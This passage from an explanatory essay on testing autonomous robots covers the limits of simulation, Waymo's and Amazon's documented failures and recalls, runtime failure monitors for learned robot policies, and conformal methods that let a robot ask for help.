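The method can also give false confidence if testers concentrate on the wrong danger. Suppose the car also hits one pedestrian in 100,000 in ordinary encounters, for a reason nobody suspected. The true rate is then about 15 per million. The test includes only 5,000 ordinary encounters, so it has a 95% chance of containing no such collision. In that case, testers would still estimate the rate at about 5 per million, with an apparent error of 6%.

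### The simulation gap

Even a well-chosen scene may play out differently in the real world than in simulation. Part of this simulation gap comes from sensing. Chur and colleagues list sensor noise and imperfect calibration among the things that simulators reproduce poorly. A simulator may also provide information that a robot's real sensors can't. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, give the example of a hot glass, which may look almost identical to a cold one. OmniGibson, a simulator of homes, includes temperature, so a safety rule that reads the temperature directly from the simulator could work perfectly there but would be useless in a real kitchen if the robot had only cameras.

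Contact is hard to calculate because the outcome can depend on small details of friction, deformation and wear. In an experiment that Tsai and colleagues describe, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller ignored the motion of the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid into account, the arm needed 0.87 seconds to stop, but the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. In a simulator that treated the container and the water as one solid object, the quicker stop would have looked better because it would not have shown the water tilting.

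People are probably the hardest part to simulate. Chur and colleagues found that realistic models of moving people, such as pedestrians, are often infeasible. A virtual pedestrian follows rules that a programmer wrote or patterns from recordings of people who may never have encountered a robot. Real pedestrians may learn that a robot always brakes for them and start stepping out in front of it.

### Can simulators reproduce real bugs?

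Robot developers commonly complain about the simulation gap. In a Carnegie Mellon University survey of 82 robotics developers, covered by The Robot Report, 85% used simulators for testing, but some thought them too unlike the real world to be useful. Other researchers checked this view against bugs that developers had already fixed.

Timperley and colleagues studied ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that runs on more than a million vehicles. They identified 228 bug fixes made before October 2017 in its software for copters, planes and ground vehicles. Most of the bugs were not hard to reproduce in simulation, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Only 10 needed particular physical hardware, 13 needed events to happen at the same time, and 22 depended on the surroundings, such as wind. But 81 appeared only with particular software settings, so testers who always used the default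 settings would have missed them. To trigger one bug, an operator only had to arm a copter that was already armed and then disarm it, after which it would not arm again.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that simulation would have found the bugs. The researchers classified most of them by reading the fixes, and a bug is much easier to reproduce after somebody has explained it. Developers may also have found some of the bugs in a simulator, which would bias the sample in simulation's favour. Timperley and colleagues caution that ArduPilot has a fairly simple control loop, and that more complex robots may have bugs that are harder to simulate. Unanticipated situations can also cause failures without any bug, because software can do exactly what its programmers intended and still do the wrong thing in a situation they had not considered.

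Thierry Sotiropoulos and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from 33 bugs in academic software for outdoor navigation. According to LAAS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, most of these faults came from the development history of the Mana robot, and testers could find them without a detailed simulation of physics. This is again a judgement made after the faults were known.

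A later study avoided this weakness by testing a farm robot called Oz in simulation and in the field in parallel. Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues found that the virtual tests revealed most of the software problems seen in the field, including the one behind the majority of failures, even though the simulated physics was crude. The virtual tests also revealed a problem that the field tests had missed, which the manufacturer confirmed. However, the simulator also produced some failures that would not occur in reality. LAAS found that certain brief violations occurred because the simulator did not model the engine's braking force. Somebody therefore has to examine each simulated failure before changing the robot.

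By 2026 the larger problem was knowing how much a set of tests had covered. Chur and colleagues compared the research on robot testing with the international standards for software testing. They found 47 papers on black-box techniques, which judge a robot by its outward behaviour, and only two on white-box techniques, which use the structure of its code. None covered boundary value analysis, which tries values just inside and just outside a limit, or checked that tests execute every statement in the code. Companies may use these methods without publishing the work. But Chur and colleagues also report that robotics lacks shared testing standards and uniform test courses, which makes results hard to compare. Without an agreed measure of coverage, a developer can report a million successful simulations that are all minor variations of a few easy scenes.

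### New combinations and new kinds of thing

Even with better coverage, a simulator contains only what its builders wrote into it or what its data recorded, so it can produce new combinations of known things more readily than new kinds of thing. Two of Amazon's problems show the difference. An engineer could have put a crane across a simulated delivery route without having heard of the crane in Tolleson, because cranes and collisions are familiar. But a simulator would not show dust disturbing an altitude sensor unless someone had programmed that effect, and anyone who thought to do so would already have suspected the problem.

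The objection is weaker than it seems, because many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. The problem that simulation revealed in Oz was new to its makers, although the scene presumably contained nothing unusual. A simulator also doesn't need to contain every object. To check that a car brakes for anything solid, a tester can put thousands of random shapes in its lane, and good results would be some evidence that it will also brake for a sofa. Property-based testing is similar. Testers state a property that must always hold, such as a speed limit, and a program varies the inputs to look for violations. Such tests work best when the danger depends on shape and motion, and less well when it depends on meaning, as with the stop sign in a worker's hand, or on something the simulator leaves out, as with the dust.

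Learned world models are a stronger reply, because engineers don't have to list their contents. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a robot's sensors will register next, given the robot's latest readings and actions. Used as a simulator, it can generate new scenes and continue them in response to what the robot does. For example, it may produce a cyclist in heavy snow even if no recording contains both. But what it can generate then depends on the recordings instead of its builders' imagination. A model trained on video may also produce a scene that looks right but gets a tyre's grip wrong, so a crash could result from an error in the simulation rather than in the robot, as with Oz's spurious failures. And if developers train the world model and the robot on the same recordings, the same situations may be missing from both, so the test would be least reliable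 where the robot is most likely to fail.

Language models offer another source of ideas, since the text they learn from covers far more situations than any fleet has encountered. Hodge and colleagues built a system around a language model small enough to run on a laptop. The model takes the robot's requirements and descriptions of the robot and its environment, and writes scenes as structured text. A second model critiques each scene, and the system runs the improved version in simulation. The first model then uses the scores either to vary a troublesome scene or to try something different. They report that the system found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than the methods they compared it with.

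That is good evidence that automatic generation beats simpler ways of searching a simulator, but much weaker evidence about what lies outside the simulator. The model works from a description that people wrote, and a critic that checks for realism may reject a scene that is strange but possible. The simulator must also be able to represent the scene. If a language model proposes a horse-drawn hearse, for example, somebody still has to model how the horse moves. Hodge and colleagues mention an earlier system that turned written descriptions into scenes for the driving simulator CARLA, and note that people sometimes had to compensate for objects the simulator lacked.

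Fleet logs contain events that nobody imagined. At Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, an event that happens once every 10 million miles will turn up about five times a quarter. Engineers can then replay it, vary it and test every later version of the software against it. This is probably the best answer to the objection that simulation tests only what engineers imagine, but it works only after a car has encountered the event on the road. An event that happens once in a billion miles would take about five years to appear at that pace, and the logs cover only places where the fleet already drives. They also contain only what the sensors registered, so a log might show that a car skidded without showing the oil on the road.

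### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, starts from this problem. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system that has no broken part but performs inadequately in some situation. The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Driving behind a lorry in good weather might be known and safe, while low sun that dazzles a camera might be known and hazardous. Unknown hazardous scenarios can only be illustrated with past examples, such as the Arizona dust, which was an unknown hazard for a drone until the desert flights.

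As Hodge and colleagues summarize the standard, clause 7 requires developers to identify triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a weakness leads to a hazard. Under clause 8, developers should reduce the remaining risk until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Clause 9 requires a testing strategy. Under clause 10, developers must show that the system handles hazards properly in known scenarios. Clause 11 covers validation against unknown scenarios, using methods such as simulation and randomized scenarios.

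Developers can't write a test for a scenario they don't know about. They can only test a wide sample of scenarios, fix what goes wrong, and use the rate at which new hazards appear to argue that the remaining ones carry little risk. A simulator can generate a very large sample, but it will omit anything the simulator doesn't model. Real-world driving provides a much smaller sample that doesn't have this limitation, so developers need both.

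The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level, but it does not require developers to find every hazard. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that developers can reduce but never eliminate the uncertainty of an open world, whether or not a vehicle uses machine learning. They conclude that companies must keep monitoring their vehicles after release, revise their safety case when experience contradicts it, and in severe cases ground the fleet until they have dealt with the problem.

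### From the simulator to a real room

The difference between what simulation can test and what needs real-world testing is especially clear in homes, because so much there depends on what objects contain, how hot they are and what happened to them earlier. Tsai and colleagues propose a sequence of tests for household robots and specify which questions each kind of test should answer. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own.

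Their simulated tests would begin with ordinary household tasks and real accidents, then change one condition at a time. Testers might ask a robot to hand over the same glass when the glass is cold, warm and dangerously hot, and check whether the robot's behaviour changes when it should. They would also vary what happened to the robot before the task. Most simulated tests start with a clean scene, but a gripper that has just touched something poisonous is still contaminated when the next task begins. A simulator can replay the same history many times and alter a single earlier event.

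From there, a search would favour the cases that came closest to physical harm or left the robot with the fewest safe ways to stop. Tsai and colleagues would score usefulness as well as safety, because otherwise a robot could get a perfect score by refusing every task. They also want the simulator to provide information about conditions such as temperature only through sensors that a real robot could carry. That would remove one source of false success, but modelling the sensors would take more work.

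The final stage is a "safety arena", a controlled physical home where robots perform the same kinds of task under the dangerous conditions found in simulation. Tests there use real sensors and don't require calculating how water sloshes or how a foot grips the floor. Testers would use harmless substitutes, such as a padded moving obstacle in place of a person. They would also keep an independent means of stopping the robot, and count each use as a rescue, not a success for the robot. Tsai and colleagues warn against treating measurements such as force or spilled water as direct evidence about injuries.

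An arena that contained only conditions taken from simulation would share some of the simulator's omissions. Real objects would partly make up for this, because they have properties and relationships that nobody had to program. In one of the paper's examples, a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher, and so pulls the pitcher off the table without touching it. A simulation can produce that accident only if the cord can bend and catch and something in the test brings it near the handle. In a room full of ordinary clutter, it can happen without anyone planning it, so the organizers would benefit from letting people who had never seen the simulations furnish some of the rooms.

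## What has happened when working robots met situations they could not handle?

Driverless taxis and delivery drones have worked in public long enough to show some of the situations they handle badly, and the best-documented ones are ordinary. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and two of Amazon's drones hit the same crane. Developers reply that a company can correct every car it owns after one makes a mistake, whereas only the driver learns from a human driver's mistake. This is often called fleet learning. Waymo's recalls can be used to test the argument, because the company has to tell NHTSA what went wrong, what it changed and when. Waymo owns the whole fleet and carries out these recalls by sending the cars new software or limiting where they may drive, without bringing them back to a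 garage.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Press accounts of what followed differ, but Waymo described the events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a freeway work zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. These closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before its cars arrived. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them.

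On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered active construction lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the work zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It did not name those hazards. If a lorry were closing in from behind, for example, the software might rate an empty lane beyond the cones as safer, even though people may be working further along it. One passenger told CBS News that on a ride that month the car sped up past construction signs and flashing lights, with police in pursuit, before it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

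Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars. According to NHTSA, the new software recognized work zones better, prioritized them more appropriately over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

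The incursions continued in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from Waymo's next filing, eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In early November, a Waymo car also approached highway patrol vehicles from behind as they held back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Police do this by driving slowly across the lanes to open a gap in the traffic ahead. The car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked the shoulder too.

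Three other cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Rivers places this on the day before the encounter with the police, which would be 5 November, since SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates that encounter to 6 November. The Burlingame incidents more likely happened on 9 November, because the filing lists three incidents for that date and the state acted two days later.

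On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The department said the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over earlier incidents in May. It made the order public on 17 November, and Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets the same week. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. At the end of November Waymo still had no final remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

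The June update did not stop the incursions. It may have made them rarer, but nobody outside Waymo can tell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it. Even a summer without incursions would have been weak evidence that the update worked. The June filing describes incidents on three dates in about the first six months of freeway service. Counting dates is better than counting cars, because several cars may have met the same closure, and it gives a rate of one every two months. At that rate, a fleet that had not improved would still have about a one-in-five chance, e^(−1.5), of going three months without an incident. By the zero-failure bound, Waymo would have needed about six months without an incident to show an improvement. The filing also mentions "other events" without describing them, so the true rate was probably higher and the necessary wait shorter.

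Waymo says none of the autumn's closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. The company provides more than half a million trips a week, so eleven incidents in 40 days come to about one per 260,000 trips, although the rate per freeway trip must be higher. The case for California's order depends on the harm a car at freeway speed could do to a road crew, and on two rounds of corrections not having kept the cars out of closed lanes.

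### An officer who went out of sight

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarizes the crash from the filing. Officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and one signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

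Thrun used a policeman signalling traffic to stop as an example in 2012, so developers had foreseen this situation for at least 14 years. The car obeyed the signal at first, but its software stopped treating the instruction as in force once the officer was out of view. Almost any human driver would have continued to obey it. A test in which the officer stayed in view would have missed the problem. Waymo installed a correction between mid-September and 6 November, so it is too early to say whether it works.

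### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped, then set off again too soon. In the incident that led NHTSA to open its first investigation in October 2025, a car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and passed close to students who were getting off.

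Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. This had not caused the problem before a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The new predictions had brought two sensible rules, stopping for school buses and keeping out of their way, into conflict.

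Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past a school bus's extended stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo released a software fix between 5 and 17 November, ahead of its normal schedule. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 cars, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault but no collisions. The board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing gives no figures for comparison.

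The violations continued. The NTSB is investigating incidents involving school buses in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026, the first of which also involved a remote assistant's mistake. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the correction was adequate, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

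Neither statement shows how well the correction worked. Installation ended eight weeks after the first known incident, and almost a year of driving followed. If the rate of violations had stayed the same, about six in seven would have come after the correction, and the growth of the fleet would have raised that share. A bare majority could therefore mean a large improvement. Waymo's months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if an officer or a camera records it. Still, those months also include at least two months of the autumn term, which is encouraging. The violations continued after the November 2025 correction, but later changes may have nearly ended them.

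Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, Austin's school district wanted the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. That would have reduced the number of children at risk near schools, though school buses also stop on streets far from any school.

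### Flooded roads

Waymo did use a restriction of this sort for floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

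The sensors and the estimate were good enough in this case, but the plan was wrong. Waymo did not say why the software slowed the car rather than stopping it. One plausible reason is that a car stopped on a fast road may be hit from behind, so a designer might reserve stopping for dangers the car has identified with near certainty.

On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where fast roads were more likely to flood. It recalled 3,791 cars and described the restrictions as an interim remedy while it developed a final one. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. The restrictions therefore did not keep the cars out of floodwater, though they were aimed at faster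 roads and some of the later incidents may have happened on slower ones.

### One crane, two drones

A crane went up in Tolleson on the morning of 1 October 2025, soon after Amazon had scanned the area. One of Amazon's MK30 drones flew into it, and another did the same about nine minutes later. Nothing in the NTSB's narrative suggests that bad weather or a departure from the planned height contributed. The route was safe according to the information Amazon had collected before the crane went up, and neither drone's own sensing prevented a collision.

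Amazon said its internal review found nothing wrong with the drones or their supporting technology. It added closer visual inspections of the landscape for moving obstructions such as cranes. Amazon may well be right that no part was broken, but ISO 21448 exists because a machine with no broken parts can still be dangerous. More frequent inspections will shorten how long a new crane goes unnoticed, but they can't eliminate that gap because a crew can put up a crane in half an hour. The drone therefore also has to detect the crane itself or receive a warning from someone on the ground.

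The second collision is harder to excuse than the first, because Amazon had already lost a drone on a fine morning and the obstacle was still there. Working out what had happened may well have taken longer than the nine minutes between the collisions, but a company can hold back its other drones before it knows why one has disappeared. An automatic rule that closed the surrounding airspace after any unexplained loss could have saved the second drone, though it would also cause some needless delays when the loss turned out to be due to a flat battery.

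### Foreseen and mishandled

Developers had foreseen all of these situations in general terms. Waymo's software had a response to potentially impassable water and special treatment for school buses, and Amazon's staff scanned for new obstacles. Learner drivers' handbooks cover work zones. The police vehicles holding back traffic are perhaps the least familiar case. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only where the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

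Waymo's cars repeatedly failed in a few common settings, which complicates the argument that robots fail mainly because of bizarre events. Koopman's imaginary car, by contrast, faces 100,000 kinds of surprise and fails in a new way each time. Developers can stage a lane closure or an encounter with a school bus on a test track as often as they need to, so Waymo's failures may be ordinary engineering problems that better testing would solve. They therefore don't prove that machines will always need people, but they can't be excused as one-in-a-billion events either.

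The cases support Koopman better when they are described in more detail. The officer was familiar, but the tests evidently missed the combination of an officer and a passing vehicle that hid the officer from view. The school-bus fault occurred only when a bus, a rule about priority vehicles and a new prediction method were combined. In the May work-zone entries and the school-bus cases, the software gave priority to the wrong one of two legitimate concerns, and the same may be true of the flood. There are many such conflicts even when each concern is common. A car with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs of rules that might conflict, and each pair may do so only in particular traffic. Testing each situation separately would not reveal these conflicts.

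The record is also biased towards ordinary situations, because regulators open investigations and companies issue recalls when they see a problem recur. School buses run every weekday of the term, so a car that mishandles them will soon be caught on camera several times. If a car does something dangerous in a situation that arises once in a decade, there is only one incident, which may never lead to a recall. The power cut in San Francisco that stopped many of Waymo's cars became well known because it affected so many at once. The recalls show that common situations still cause trouble, but they can't show what share of the remaining risk comes from rare ones.

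### Does every failure improve the whole fleet?

Fleet learning requires somebody to notice a failure, find its cause, write a correction, test it, install it on every car, and then check that the failure has stopped. Waymo's filings, together with press reports of the November recalls, show how long this took.

| Problem | First event described | Remedy across the fleet | Interval | Afterwards |
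|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 days | Further violations; no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
| Freeway work zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 days | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |
| Flooded fast roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 (driving restrictions only) | Same day | Cars entered flooded streets; service paused in two states in May |
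| Officers' hand signals | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 days | Too early to judge |

Waymo has a real advantage over any human institution, none of which could retrain several thousand drivers in 56 days and be sure that every one had received the lesson. Some of Waymo's earlier corrections may also have lasted. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) mentions recalls over the predicted movement of a towed vehicle and over the detection of poles. Neither problem reappears in the filings on school buses, floods, work zones or hand signals. This is only mild evidence that the corrections lasted, because a problem can recur without causing a new recall.

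The fleet drives many miles during these delays. At its mid-2026 pace, it covers roughly 100 million miles in 182 days. Cars that received the hand-signal correction in September went without it for less time, but all of them drove for at least four months after the crash before receiving it. Several cars may also repeat a mistake before anyone notices it, as seven did on 18 May. People also make mistakes in the same places, but a driver who has seen a lane closure can tell a colleague to avoid it. Waymo can send such a warning to its whole fleet in moments if it can detect the first incursion. For a temporary hazard such as a lane closure or a crane, a quick warning is more useful than a software correction that arrives two months later.

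Updates can also spread new faults. The school-bus problem first appeared after a release that was meant to improve the cars and reached more than 3,000 of them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. This applies to any software change, so a fleet that updates often repeatedly takes that risk. Waymo limits the risk by installing releases gradually, but a fault that leads to only about one citation per million miles can easily go unnoticed during a gradual release. The 12 known school-bus citations accumulated over seven weeks, or about 14 million miles at NHTSA's autumn 2025 figure of about two million miles a week for the fleet.

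The most serious weakness in the argument for fleet learning is that a company can correct a fault without correcting the wider problem. In April, Waymo's cars missed signs on closed ramps, and in May they drove between cones. By November, one was trying to pass a police roadblock. An engineer could count these as three faults and report progress on the first two, but a road worker faces the same danger in all three, a car coming through a closure. If the June software had given the cars a general rule, such as never entering a lane that people have closed, it should have prevented most of the autumn incidents too. Better recognition of particular signs and cones would prevent only incidents like those already logged.

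Waymo's advantage over human drivers in pedestrian injury crashes hardly changed while its mileage grew almost fivefold, which is consistent with a moderate view of fleet learning. The company was moving into new areas during that time, so corrections based on its growing log of failures may have offset harder driving conditions, or they may have had little effect on crashes of this type.

Restricting where a robot operates is much faster than correcting the robot, but how well a restriction works depends on whether its boundary can be mapped in advance. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways because every freeway is on its maps and stays in place. Floodwater and temporary lane closures can appear between map updates, and restrictions based on forecasts or planned roadworks will miss some of them. The car then has to recognize the boundary and respond correctly. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car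 recognized the boundary but did not respond correctly.

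## Can a robot recognise a situation it cannot handle, and what can it do then?

Before a robot can stop or ask for help, something has to detect that there is a problem. A runtime monitor checks the robot while it works and triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. Some checks are easy, such as comparing the charge left in a drone's battery with the charge needed to fly home. Learned policies, neural networks that turn camera images into movements, are harder to check because they produce a movement for every image, including images unlike anything in their training data. Many recent experiments concern vision-language-action models, large policies that control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction.

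### What a monitor can measure

A monitor can measure how unfamiliar the robot's input is. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does this with the features that a policy computes just before it chooses a movement. The method records the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features over the training data, where the covariance describes how the features vary together. While the robot works, the monitor calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance of the current features f from the mean, (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), and raises an alarm when this distance exceeds a threshold.

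For a single feature, this is the square of the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. With several features, the measure is also larger when the combination of values is unusual. Among adults, a height of 1.90 metres and a weight of 50 kg are each somewhat unusual, but a person with both is very rare, so the distance is large.

A detector of unfamiliar input can raise an alarm at a harmless scene, such as a kitchen with new wallpaper, and miss a dangerous one that looks familiar. Waymo's cars encountered school buses every weekday of term, so such a detector would probably have raised no alarm when a software change made the cars drive past the buses' stop arms.

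Disagreement among several models is another warning sign. Developers train a few networks on the same examples from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the examples determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. Running several networks takes more computing power, and they can all make the same mistake because they learned from the same data.

Seligmann and colleagues use a check that needs less computation and compares a policy's new plan with its previous one. The policy predicts a sequence of movements, the robot carries out only the first part, and the policy then predicts a new sequence. The check compares the unused end of the old plan with the start of the new one, which covers the same period. An occasional difference is normal, but if the plans repeatedly conflict, the policy is probably failing. Running this check and the unfamiliarity detector together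 added only 1% to 2% to the time two policies took to compute their movements.

A third approach trains a monitor to predict task failure from recordings of successful and failed attempts. Task failure is what the operator cares about, but examples of it are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and a new failure may not resemble any that were recorded.

### How well monitors work on real robots

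Seligmann and colleagues tested their detectors on six real manipulation tasks, with roughly 80 runs of each policy. On a long task involving a drawer, the results depended heavily on the policy. A false alarm here means an alarm during a successful run.

| Policy | Detector | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Unfamiliar input | 96% | 7% |
| X-VLA | Contradictory plans | 40% | 0% |
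| X-VLA | Either | 96% | 7% |
| π0.5 | Unfamiliar input | 61% | 12% |
| π0.5 | Contradictory plans | 50% | 25% |
| π0.5 | Either | 69% | 33% |

For π0.5, adding the second detector caught another 8% of failures but nearly tripled the false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns of the same risk with its own monitor, Sentinel, which looks for erratic movements and separately uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress.

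Even the best result in the table would mean mostly false alarms in a robot that rarely fails. Suppose the robot fails in 10 of 1,000 tasks. A monitor that catches 96% of failures and raises false alarms in 7% of successful tasks would detect nearly all ten failures. It would also interrupt about 69 of the 990 successful tasks, so only about one alarm in eight would be real.

Seligmann and colleagues say their monitor can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instructions, because the robot's features and plans look normal. They add that the monitor offers no formal guarantee and should not be the only protection for people nearby.

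In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a failure predictor that also tries to explain its alarms. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the policy's internal activity as a few active features. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as the gripper being near a bowl or being about to close. If the about-to-close feature is active but the near-the-bowl feature is not, the monitor can report that the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

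In simulation, this monitor caught 99% of π0.5's failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. On a physical Franka arm that had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. It typically raised the alarm two seconds before the operator stopped the arm.

In another task, the arm had to stack two cups inside a third. The monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, because those ended before the arm reached any state that the monitor had learned to judge. On the physical robot, the main versions' results were statistically compatible with chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how little of each failure was recorded, not to the small number of attempts. The operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of its frames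 showed the failure. The explanations were less reliable than the alarms and identified the right kind of failure in only three of the eight stove failures that the researchers could score.

### Asking for help when more than one action is plausible

A robot can also ask for help before it does anything wrong. In Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015), the engineer Satyandra Gupta described a robot that picks parts from a mixed bin and calls a remote person if it is unsure that it can pick up the right one. He called this "human-on-call", in contrast to having a person watch the robot all the time. It requires a rule for how unsure the robot must be before it calls.

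In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) derived such a rule from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers with a known error rate. Their system, KnowNo, prompts a language model to list possible next steps for a robot, adds "an option not listed here", and has the model give each option a confidence score between 0 and 1. These scores may be badly wrong, so the researchers first calibrate them on cases where they know the correct step.

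Each calibration case has a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct step, so a high score means the model assigned low confidence to the correct step. For N cases and a target error of ε, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. With 99 cases and a target error of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

Suppose this score is 0.8. In a new case, KnowNo keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the model might give the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30. KnowNo keeps both, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl had 0.90 and nothing else reached 0.2, the robot would act without asking.

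The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest old score, in which case the correct step is in the set. If the person then always chooses correctly, the robot picks the right step at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, although a poor model produces larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%, but the plans' success rate stayed on target.

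The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the researchers might have collected. With any one set, the true rate would usually be between 84% and 95%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, which gave them 99% confidence of meeting their target with the set they had.

In a real office kitchen, a mobile robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, it would have completed 51%. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and assumes that the written description of the scene is complete and that the robot can carry out the plan. In another test, a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, which it had been told only in part, completed 74% of trials against a target of 75%, but asked at least one question in 92% of them. The researchers had made the instructions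 ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less often.

### Why novelty breaks the guarantee

The argument about ranks fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Suppose the calibration kitchens contained only plain plastic and plain metal bowls, and the robot then moves to a home with ceramic bowls that have a thin metallic rim. The model might give "put the ceramic bowl in the microwave" a confidence of 0.95, leaving only that option in the set, so the robot starts the microwave without asking. Scores for such bowls would be much higher than the calibration scores, so they would not be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The robot could not detect this from the calculation, because it can't compute the score of a new case without knowing the correct answer.

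A new case can still fall under the guarantee. If one in 50 calibration cases was a one-off oddity, and one in 50 future cases is too, the average success rate is still at least 90%. But the permitted 10% of errors may include every oddity. The guarantee applies only to the average across all cases, so a robot could meet its target while failing every time in the rare situations that make up a heavy tail.

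An error rate of 10% is also far too high for anything that could injure someone, and a lower target needs more data. With 99 cases, the strictest possible target is 1%, which puts the threshold at the highest score. Seligmann and colleagues used the same method to set their alarm thresholds from 20 successful runs with a 5% target. The formula gives 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to 20, so the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. One odd run can therefore raise it and make the monitor miss real failures. An error rate of one in a million would take about a million calibration cases. Ren and colleagues needed an hour and a half to label 400 simple cases, so a million would take one person about two years, by which time the robot's software and surroundings may well have changed.

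### Keeping a simpler controller in reserve

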